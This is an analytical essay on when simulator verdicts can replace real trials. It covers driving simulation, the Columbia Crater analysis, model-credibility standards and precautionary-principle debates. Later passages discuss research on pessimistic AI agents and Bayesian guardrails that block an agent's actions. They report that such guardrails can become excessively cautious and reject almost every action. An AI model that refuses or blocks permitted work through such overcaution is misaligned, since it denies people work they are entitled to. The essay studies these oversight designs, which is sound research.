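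Some conclusions carry over from simulation to the real world. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) transferred driving systems trained in simulation to the kind of sensor input and controls that a real vehicle uses. It reports that the system with the best safety record in simulation was also the best on a full-scale vehicle. But that system completed only 8 of 30 drives in one stage of the simulated tests, after the researchers replaced the clean sensor input with a noisier version. The simulator was a good guide to which system was safer, but that doesn't mean it could reliably show whether any of them was safe enough.

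These studies show that carefully built simulators can have material gaps, but they don't measure how often simulator verdicts are wrong in ordinary use. The simulation disagreed with the real car in three of the six combinations in the table, but the team had designed some of the courses to be difficult, and a small car in a laboratory may not represent full-size vehicles. The fidelity rule can be justified at a much lower error rate. With the harms assumed at the chemical plant, a trial was worthwhile even if the chance that a favourable verdict was wrong was little more than 1%.

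### Columbia and the Crater model

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch. The foam punched through the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing, letting hot air in during the descent. Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, so NASA had about two weeks to assess the damage.

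The engineers turned to Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles on the shuttle's underside:

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *ρ*ₚ^0.27 · (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *ρ*ₜ^(1/6)).

Here *p* is the depth, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, *ρ*ₚ is its density and *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface. *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from fitting the equation to experiments. If the shape, density and speed stay the same, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

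The experiments used pieces of at most 3 cubic inches. According to the Board, nobody tested larger ones because NASA did not believe that such debris could hit the shuttle. The Board estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest piece tested, and the engineers' upper estimate during the flight was 640 times. But the foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were all within the model's validated ranges. Only its diameter, at 6 inches against a limit of 2, was clearly outside. Someone who checked only the other three inputs could have thought that the model applied.

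Engineers called Crater "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than they observed in tests with small debris. Those tests had targeted single tiles and gave no information about foam hundreds of times larger, which might, for instance, hit several tiles at once. The Board says that the model's precision outside its validated limits is unknown.

A Boeing engineer who had used Crater only twice before ran the calculation, and it predicted damage deeper than the tile. This suggested that the heat of re-entry could burn through the shuttle's skin. The team discounted the prediction because they believed that Crater always overestimated damage and knew that the equation ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone all the way through the tile.

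The team treated a second warning in much the same way. The wing's front edge was made of carbon panels, for which engineers had a similar equation based on tests with small pieces of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one possible path for the foam ended in a strike at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that even this strike would not penetrate. The hole was in these panels, but the team did no further analysis of damage to them.

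Crater's prediction was unfavourable, and the engineers replaced it with a favourable one. A general instruction to distrust simulators outside their validated range wouldn't have helped, since the team dismissed Crater's prediction out of distrust. They were then relying on a new simulator, Crater plus the engineers' corrections, which nobody had compared with real data either. Under the fidelity rule, neither prediction could settle whether the shuttle was safe to return, so the obvious next step was to look at the wing.

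### Three requests for photographs

Engineers and managers did try to get a look at it. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit, and the Board counted three separate requests:

- On the second day of the flight, Bob Page, who led the group that analysed launch images, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center.
- On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, who ran the office responsible for integrating the shuttle's systems.
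- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team analysing the strike, e-mailed an engineering manager, Paul Shack.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began to look for suitable cameras. On the seventh day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None said yes, and she stopped the effort. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request within 90 minutes of when it was made. Ham said after the accident that she had not known the analysts wanted pictures, but the Board points out that she never asked them. On the fourteenth day, the Defense Department's offer of help came up again. A senior official agreed to accept it only as a low priority that would not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any pictures.

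A contractor's manager told the analysts that NASA would seek images only if the need was "mandatory". To show that it was, the analysts had to know how serious the damage was, and they needed the images to find that out. The circularity objection to the necessity rule describes the same problem. The Board found that managers had reversed NASA's usual burden of proof. The usual burden was to prove that a situation was safe, but here the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe.

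But photographing the shuttle's wing would not have been a real trial. It would have taken some crew time and interrupted a few experiments while the shuttle turned. The necessity rule puts the burden on the party that wants more evidence because a trial may hurt people, and that reason doesn't apply to a photograph. Columbia is therefore not a fair test of the rule where it makes most sense. The accident shows how much harm the same burden can do when an organisation applies it to observations that endanger nobody.

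According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". That would have been a good reason to refuse if it were true, but nobody had checked. The Board later asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had learned of the damage early. A repair in orbit would have been very risky, but a rescue looked difficult but feasible. By working around the clock, NASA could have launched the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February. This assumed that the preparations went smoothly and that NASA was willing to expose a second crew to the risk of another foam strike.

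Past flights had made the managers less worried than they should have been. The Board found six earlier flights that lost foam from the same part of the tank and landed safely. By the zero-failure formula, six safe landings rule out only a risk above about 39% for each such loss. The pieces had also differed in size and in where they hit.

A different burden of proof might not have saved the crew, because the Board also blames pressure to keep to the launch schedule, poor communication and safety staff who did not speak up. Still, managers stopped worrying because of an analysis that went far outside its test data. If they had needed proof that the shuttle was safe, that analysis would have given them a reason to order the photographs.

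### Grading the burden by what depends on the model

Engineering standards require stronger evidence for a simulator when more depends on its results. Requiring the same proof for every simulator would be impractical, because engineers run thousands of simulations, and most could not hurt anyone if they were wrong.

The best-known scheme is V&V 40, a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks the results against reality. Users first state the question they want to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. They then rate the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together these ratings determine the model risk, and the higher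 the risk, the more evidence users must provide.

The scheme can be applied to the chemical plant, whose engineers might use one simulator in three ways.

| Use of the simulator | Influence | Consequence | Model risk | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings to study in the laboratory | Medium | Low | Low | Correct equations and rough agreement with past records |
| Choosing a setting to try on the reactor, with operators watching | Medium | High | Medium | Component tests and comparisons at nearby flows |
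| Switching to the new setting without a trial | High | High | High | Comparisons at the new flow, within a tolerance fixed in advance |

In the last row, the simulator is the only safeguard against a mistake causing a runaway, while in the middle row the trial provides a second check. Under the expected-cost model, skipping a trial also required more certainty than running one, but the grading gives this ordering without a probability estimate.

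Influence and consequence are rated with labels such as "medium" and "high", which can't be multiplied, although people sometimes describe model risk as the product of the two. Another team might call the risk in the middle row high and ask for more evidence. The scheme makes such disagreements visible but doesn't resolve them.

American regulators have adopted this approach for medical devices. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out a "risk-informed" framework for judging the models that manufacturers submit, and includes recommendations for using V&V 40 within it. A manufacturer has to show that its simulation is credible before the agency will accept it, which is the fidelity rule with a variable standard of proof.

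However, MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the framework covers only models based on physics or known mechanisms, not standalone machine-learning models. An engineer can examine the equations in a physics model to judge whether they should still hold a little outside the tested range. A neural network that has learned a reactor's behaviour from data has no such equations to examine, so judging its fidelity depends more on direct comparisons with the real reactor.

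NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the response to the Columbia accident. It has analysts score a model on several factors, including its validation, the quality of its input data, its past use and its users' qualifications. If an analysis goes beyond the model's stated limits, as the Crater analysis did, the report to decision-makers must carry an explicit warning.

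Vehicle regulators put the burden on the manufacturer. Under the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers may use virtual tests as evidence if they demonstrate that the whole chain of simulation tools is credible for that purpose, including by comparing its results with physical tests. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests. United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving divide credibility into five properties: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

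Neither regulation relies on simulation alone, since both also provide for physical tests of the vehicle. This limits the simulator's influence, and therefore the harm that an undetected gap between the simulator and reality could do.

### Rare events

Critics object that nobody can meet the fidelity rule for serious accidents, where it matters most, because these are so rare that there may be no real cases to compare with the simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) observes that researchers still have no rigorous way to measure a driving simulator's fidelity and translate it into a figure for risk. It proposes a first formal measure as a starting point.

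The objection applies equally to real trials. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Each software change could require new evidence, and the driving would expose other people to the failures it was meant to find. If a trial can't settle the question either, the rarity of accidents is no reason to lower the standard for the simulator.

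Proving that a simulator is faithful can also be much easier than proving that a car is safe by driving it. Suppose a danger, such as a van pulling out from behind a parked lorry, arises once in 10,000 trips. Engineers run 3,000 simulated versions and the car passes every one, which puts its failure rate in the simulator below about 0.1%. If the simulator is right, this danger causes at most one crash in ten million trips. But if failures don't show up in the simulator, as happened in the indoor simulation for the depth-sensor system, and the real car fails half the time, the danger causes one crash in 20,000 trips. That is 500 times as many, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal it.

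The engineers can instead stage the same situation on a test track, using a soft dummy van, and compare each run with the simulation. If they do this 299 times and the real car never fails where the simulator predicted a pass, the rate of hidden failures is probably below 1%. The danger then causes at most about 1.1 crashes per million trips. This limit is eleven times the figure from the simulator alone, but establishing it takes 299 staged tests instead of hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, because the engineers don't have to wait for the danger to arise by itself. Some statistical methods also use these matched runs to correct the simulator.

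This method has two large gaps. It covers only the dangers on the engineers' list, and Zhao and colleagues point out that testing every scenario on a list doesn't show how much risk remains. It also works only when engineers can stage the danger safely. They can drive a car into a soft dummy 299 times, but they can't stage 299 runaways in a full-size reactor. If component tests aren't good enough either, the controller keeps its old setting under the fidelity rule.

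### Useful models that nobody has proved faithful

Another objection is that the rule would forbid very useful models. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated tests for driving systems, does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. It pairs each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same place with the same traffic, so researchers can see whether a single change makes a system fail. Banning such tests until someone had proved them faithful would be absurd.

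The fidelity rule restricts the use of an unproven simulator only when its results would replace a real trial. Researchers can still use the simulator to look for faults, compare designs or choose which situations to test on a track. Mistakes in these uses cost money but don't put an untested system on the road. For example, engineers might spend a month repairing the camera system for a failure that happens only in simulation.

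Companies already seem to work roughly this way. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists in testing automated driving, each at a different company. These companies use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for situations too dangerous to stage. They keep physical tests for questions that depend on hardware, sensors or communication delays. According to Song and colleagues, the two kinds of test provide different evidence and do not replace each other. But the companies have not solved the problem of deciding when the evidence is sufficient. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine specialists through people they already knew.

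Grading therefore answers this complaint well, because most uses of most models can do little harm and so need little proof. Grading helps less with the problem of rare events, since calling a decision "high risk" raises the amount of evidence required without making more evidence available.

Grading can also fail because of who does it. A company that wants to avoid expensive validation can rate its model's influence as low by pointing to other evidence, even if that evidence comes from a model with the same faults. An independent assessor can catch this, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the grade or at least check it.

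A poor grade also doesn't protect anyone unless it changes what people do. Crater would have failed any honest assessment, since it was the main quantitative evidence in a decision on which seven lives depended and its test data stopped at 3 cubic inches. The engineers told the manager who received their results that the debris was far larger than anything in the database and that they did not know where it had hit. He gave the mission's managers a short oral summary that mentioned some of this uncertainty, and according to the Board nobody asked a technical question. A rule requiring pictures whenever the model was outside its validated range would probably have been more useful than a more detailed score.

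Even that rule would not have covered every case. If neither the pictures nor a spacewalk had clearly shown the damage, NASA could have kept the crew in orbit for only about two more weeks before carbon dioxide built up in the cabin. It would then have had to choose between a normal return, an improvised repair and a rescue that put four more astronauts at risk, without proof that any option was safe.

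## What precaution recommends when every option carries risk

People who face a serious danger and have no proof either way often appeal to the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. The principle comes from environmental law. It has several versions that lead to different decisions about the same reactor, so it doesn't settle who carries the burden of proof, though it seems to.

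### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

The other standard text comes from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists took part. They agreed that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

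Under the Rio Declaration, someone can oppose a protective measure because it costs too much or the threat is minor, but not merely because the science is unsettled. The Wingspread Statement also assigns the burden of proof.

Neither text mentions simulators. To apply them at the chemical plant, people first have to decide which option is the threatening activity.

| The threat | Under Rio | Under Wingspread |
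|---|---|---|
| The real trial | Doubt about the danger is no reason to delay a ban on the trial | The engineers who want the trial must show that it is safe |
| Relying on a favourable verdict | Doubt about the simulator's errors is no reason to skip affordable checks, perhaps including a trial | The owner who wants to switch over must show that the new setting is safe |
| Abstention | Doubt about the new setting is no reason to put up with a harmful old one | Whoever wants to keep the old setting must show that it is safe |

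If the activity is relying on the simulator, Wingspread comes close to the fidelity rule, since the simulator's results can't prove safety until someone has shown that the simulator is faithful. If the activity is the trial, Wingspread still differs from the necessity rule, because it requires proof that the trial is harmless rather than proof that the simulator is inadequate. Engineers who propose lowering the flow by 1% for a minute might easily prove that the trial is harmless without proving that the simulator is inadequate. The reverse is true if they have found a large error in the simulator but can't say how fast the temperature would climb.

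The last row looks odd for the plant, where the old setting only wastes energy. It makes more sense for the company with 1,000 driverless cars if their current software has a fault that injures people and the update would fix it, because leaving the cars alone is then the threat. People seldom describe doing nothing as an activity, so in practice the Wingspread statement tends to favor whatever is already happening. It partly corrects for this by calling for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action, but it gives no method for choosing among them.

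### The objection that precaution forbids every option

Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. If it forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it rules out every option, because precautions carry risks too. At the plant, a trial of the new setting might burst the vessel, and so might switching to the new setting untested. Keeping the old setting uses more electricity, and generating it may pollute the air people breathe. A strict enough principle forbids all three. Anyone who thinks it favours one of them is probably considering only one of the dangers.

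Critics argue that the precautionary principle is trivial if read weakly and contradicts itself if read strongly. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The weak reading is only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, and critics say no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions anyway.

One common reply is to ignore dangers with too little evidence behind them. Hopster reports that scholars who otherwise disagree about the principle accept that a threat must be a realistic possibility. This rules out the argument that low flow might start a war. But as Steel points out, the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution also passes the evidence threshold, as the pollution from the power station probably does.

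Another reply is that the duty not to harm people outweighs the duty to help them. That seems to favour leaving the valve alone, since the controller then does nothing new. Steel objects that the precautionary principle's main purpose is to justify regulation, and a regulator who bans something is acting. By the same reasoning, an inspector who forbids the car company to install a life-saving update is acting, not merely failing to help.

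### Whether precaution conflicts with rational choice

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more formal argument. He concedes that the principle may not contradict itself but claims that it conflicts with other requirements of sensible decision-making. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of his main theorem:

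- Of two acts, people should prefer the one less likely to have a fatal outcome, if the outcomes are equally bad, the risks are not negligible and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- People should not prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
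- People can rank all acts consistently from better to worse.

Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four premises. Most of the conflict is between the first two. Suppose an owner must choose between two cooling settings, one with a 4% chance of a runaway and large savings, the other with a 2% chance and smaller savings. If the second premise is true, some amount of savings should make the owner indifferent between them. If the first is true and two percentage points is a large enough difference, the owner should prefer the safer setting regardless of the savings.

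Boyer-Kassem rejects the second premise. He argues that calling an outcome fatal means ordinary benefits can't compensate for it, so anyone who accepts the precautionary principle has already rejected the trade-off that the premise assumes. He also objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas people often invoke precaution when they can't write one.

His third objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He describes a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that one repair method kills the team in a single scenario with a 10% chance, and the other kills it in any of five scenarios with a 6% chance each. Peterson's premise favours the second method because 6% is less than 10%, even though that method's total risk is 30%. If an analyst lists the five scenarios as one, the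 recommendation reverses.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, replies that the conflict remains even when people can't compare all outcomes or likelihoods. One of his theorems needs only two premises. The first rules out whichever of two acts has the greater chance of catastrophe, and allows both if the chances are equal. The second is that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible.

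The two premises conflict when, for example, two cooling settings have the same 2% chance of a runaway but one is more likely to save energy. The first premise leaves both settings acceptable, while the second selects the one more likely to save energy. A defender of precaution could drop the clause about equal chances and use savings to break ties. Stewart acknowledges this option, and he also extends Peterson's other theorem, which has no such clause.

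For the plant, the dispute is about whether any amount of savings can offset a small increase in the chance of a runaway. Under the expected-cost model it can, because a runaway counts as twenty times as bad as losing the savings. An owner who uses that model can't also promise always to choose the option with the lowest chance of a runaway, since keeping that promise would require giving up even large savings for a tiny reduction in danger.

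### When to prepare for the worst case

Other philosophers restrict the principle to cases where it gives sensible advice. Many of them start from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows its weakness with a choice between one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

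In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they might gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

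The plant's invented figures show what these conditions add. The table gives each option's worst cost and its largest regret, meaning the most by which it could turn out worse than the best available choice. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest such regret, is the main rival to maximin. The third row describes an imaginary trial that costs 8, does no harm and never misses a danger.

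| Option | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Act untested | 1,000 | 950 |
| Trial as described earlier | 1,108 | 1,058 |
| Harmless, infallible trial | 58 | 8 |
| Abstain | 50 | 50 |

Maximin selects abstention. It ranks the ordinary trial below switching over without a test, because the trial could cause harm itself, miss the danger and still be followed by a full runaway. Maximin also rejects the harmless, infallible trial, whose worst outcome is paying for the trial and losing the savings, whereas minimax regret selects it.

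Gardiner's conditions remove the absurd result. A trial that can't hurt anyone has no unacceptable outcome, so maximin doesn't apply to the choice between it and abstention. The conditions do support leaving the valve alone if the only trial available could burst the vessel, the savings are minor and nobody can estimate the danger even roughly. If engineers can narrow the probability to between 2% and 15%, Gardiner's first condition no longer holds, and the expected-cost model favours a trial.

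Steel doubts that easy cases reveal much about precaution. When a precaution has only minor drawbacks and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost every decision rule recommends it, so the case gives no guidance for hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and points instead to the varied precautions that people use in navigation. Steel's criticism is fair for the driverless cars, where withholding the update also injures people. It matters less at the plant, where engineers may not recognize an easy case if they assume that doubt about a simulator always calls for a trial.

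### Consistency and proportionality

Steel thinks a precaution should be proportionate to the risk, and he tries to make this vague idea precise enough to answer the charge of incoherence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that he treats precaution as a family of rules. Each rule specifies how much evidence is needed, how serious the harm must be and what people should do in response.

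Proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing, among consistent precautions, one with less harmful side effects.

Suppose the present fault in the driverless cars causes four crashes a month, and there is credible evidence that the update contains a worse one. If it does, installing the update on every car could cause 300 crashes a month, while trying it on five cars would add one or two to the current four. A rule against any option that might cause one crash a month forbids all three options, including withholding the update, so it fails the consistency test. If the threshold is 100 crashes a month, the rule forbids only the full installation, and the company may either withhold the update or test it on five cars.

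At the plant, a rule against any credible chance of a runaway would forbid both the untested switch and the trial. It would allow the old setting, which has worked safely for years, so the rule passes the consistency test and the valve stays where it is. A rule against more than a 1% chance of serious injury might allow the trial if the emergency cooling has proved reliable.

This answers Sunstein's objection for any particular decision, because it disqualifies any rule that forbids every option. But several consistent rules usually remain. If the car company forbade anything that might cause five crashes a month, it could withhold the update but not test it, and the old fault would go on injuring people. Someone still has to defend the chosen threshold, probably by comparing the harms.

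### The proactionary principle

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, proposed the opposite default. His proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict an innovation. It requires them to count the opportunities the restriction would destroy, rely on science rather than popular fears, and keep the restriction proportionate to the risk. More argues that people rarely recognise the most important inventions in advance and can't always study a new technology thoroughly before anyone uses it.

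At the plant, this principle would allow the engineers to try the new setting unless someone showed that the trial was too dangerous. It would equally allow the owner to skip the trial and switch over after a favourable result from a doubtful simulator, so More's default does not favour experiments alone.

The case for More's position depends on being able to correct mistakes, which is usually possible with a vending machine but not with a reactor that has burst. More does ask people to weigh the probability and size of each harm, and someone who does this honestly for the reactor may reach a conclusion close to Steel's. They would still disagree about which side should prevail when the weighing is inconclusive.

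### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Irreversibility is a reason for caution even without fear of the worst case. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). They considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area, where a developer can wait and build later but can't restore the area after building on it.

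If an action brings a gain of 10 but has a one-in-four chance of also causing permanent damage of 30, the expected value of acting now is 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5. Never acting is worth 0, so a simple comparison of the two favours going ahead.

Now suppose the agent can wait and find out whether the damage would occur, which lowers its payoff by 2. It will act only if the answer is no, which happens three times in four. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 5.5, more than twice as much as acting now. This calculation doesn't assume that the agent dislikes risk. Waiting is better because the agent can still act later but can't undo an action it has already taken.

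If the agent could reverse the action at the first sign of trouble and lose only 4 overall, acting now would be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 6.5, so the agent would do better to act and watch what happens.

Waiting helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. If a study would detect the damaging case with probability *w* and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 0.5 + 5*w*. If the study can't detect that case, waiting is worth 0.5, the value of acting now minus the loss from the delay. Waiting is better than acting immediately only if the study has more than a 40% chance of detecting the damaging case.

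At the plant, a delay provides information if the engineers use it to test components, but not if they only watch the reactor run at high flow. A controller that abstains should therefore be able to report what evidence it is waiting for and when that evidence will arrive.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the old setting were slowly corroding the vessel, each month of waiting would shorten its life, and the engineers would have to weigh that loss against what they could learn by waiting.

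### Agents that assume the worst plausible model

Some AI researchers have turned precaution into a mathematical rule for an agent that learns about the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many models of its environment and updates their probabilities as it observes events. It also has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step it proceeds roughly as follows:

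1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a fixed share β of the total.
2. It looks for the policy whose expected reward is highest under whichever of those models is worst for it.
3. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor looks better by more than a random margin, or if every policy is worth nothing in the worst case, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

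Cohen and Hutter prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. They don't need to tell it which events are bad. For any such event, the agent's list includes a copy of the true model, changed so that all rewards are zero forever after the event. Until the event happens, the copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no observation can make it less credible relative to the true model. As long as the copy is among the models the agent keeps, any policy that immediately causes the event looks worthless.

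The chance that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model and *c* is the starting probability of the altered copy divided by *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 10%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.995%. With β at 99%, the formula guarantees nothing. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the choices can help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

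The agent also learns to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and it asks for help less and less often. The proofs assume that the true environment is on its list of models, that the mentor's policy is on a similar list, and that real rewards never fall to zero. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the learning takes, and the full calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

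At the plant, such a controller would probably leave the first use of low flow to a human engineer. This is true of useful new actions as well as harmful ones, because the theorem applies equally to both. The engineer would still have to decide whether a trial was worth its risk, and the controller's pessimism would not prevent a mistake in that decision.

### Refusing an action that a plausible theory calls harmful

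In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate check that can block an agent's proposed actions. The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit under any sufficiently plausible theory.

Three invented theories about the deposits in the plant's cooling jacket show how this differs from taking an average.

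| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| No deposits | 90% | 0.1% |
| Thin deposits | 8% | 2% |
| Thick deposits | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of a runaway is about 1.5%. If the limit is 5%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the controller switch over. The cautious guardrail uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is 1%, the theory of thick deposits is plausible and the guardrail blocks the switch. If α is 5%, that theory is excluded, the highest remaining prediction is 2%, and the guardrail allows the switch.

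To get a guarantee, the designers choose an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and set α below δ times the true theory's initial probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then always stays among the plausible ones, so the highest risk they predict is never lower than the real risk. If the true theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.5%.

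When observations are independent and come from an unchanging process, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted risk and uses the theory with the largest product. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and its assumption of an unchanging process fails for a plant whose deposits are growing.

Both results require the true theory to be on the list from the start. If nobody thought of deposits, no choice of α will add them. The proofs also assume exact probabilities, which a neural network can only approximate. Nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, so the designers have to guess how small α should be.

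Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm gave a random reward around an unknown average, and the machine exploded if a single reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The average-risk guardrail also prevented all deaths when the limit was low enough. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that extreme caution reduces earnings than that the α guardrail has any practical advantage over averaging.

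The starting probabilities partly explain that drawback. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.005%. So many theories then remain under consideration that at least one usually predicts an explosion.

Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the risk limit was 10% per turn. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%.

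Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the problems they have not solved, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might reduce it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and another group of co-authors, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They proposed using it as a guardrail, among other things, to estimate whether another AI's action would cause harm. The designers would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

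They would also have to decide what happens after a refusal. In the experiment, if the guardrail rejected every arm, the game ended and nobody was hurt. The plant can likewise go back to its old setting. The car company has no safe fallback, because its existing software injures people while the update is withheld. A guardrail that checks only the update will miss those injuries, and one that also checks the decision to withhold it may reject both options.

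## Statistical procedures for trusting, testing or refusing

An agent that refuses whenever some plausible theory predicts harm needs a list of theories that includes the true one. Statisticians and engineers have proposed four kinds of procedure that rely more on measurements. The procedures differ in what has to be proved and in what happens when nobody can prove it.

| Approach | What someone must prove | Data used | Result when data are lacking |
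|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the simulator's error | The error stays below a stated limit | Simulated and real results under the same conditions | The limit grows until no plan fits within it |
| Correct the simulator's results | The new policy's average real performance lies in a stated interval | Real trials of the new policy, plus simulations | The interval is too wide to support a decision |
| Buy information | Nothing, because the designer assumes how closely the simulator tracks reality | Whichever of simulation and experiment reveals more per unit of effort | The algorithm runs more tests |
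| Certify the new policy | Its average harm in the real world is below a limit | Real records of the old policy | The old policy stays in use |

### Planning within a bound on the error

Engineers who can't make a simulator exact may still be able to put a limit on its error. If a reactor never runs more than 3 degrees hotter than the simulator predicts, a setting with a predicted peak 4 degrees below the danger point is safe, whatever causes the error.

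Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate a separate limit for each state of a system and each command. They compare a simple mathematical model, *f*, with a detailed simulator, *f̂*, whose results vary randomly from run to run. They look for a gap function γ such that

|E[*f̂*(*x*, *u*)] − *f*(*x*, *u*)| ≤ γ(*x*, *u*)

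for every state *x* and command *u*, where E is the average over the random variation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of states dense enough that every possible state is close to one of them.
2. For each grid state and command, compare the model's prediction with the average of many simulator runs.
3. Fit a smooth function that lies above all the differences.
4. Raise it by one margin for the states between grid points and another for random error in the averages.
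5. Design a controller that still works if every prediction is wrong by as much as γ.

The method was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier controller, which ignored random variation, caused collisions in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The new controller caused none, which puts its collision rate from that point below about 0.3%.

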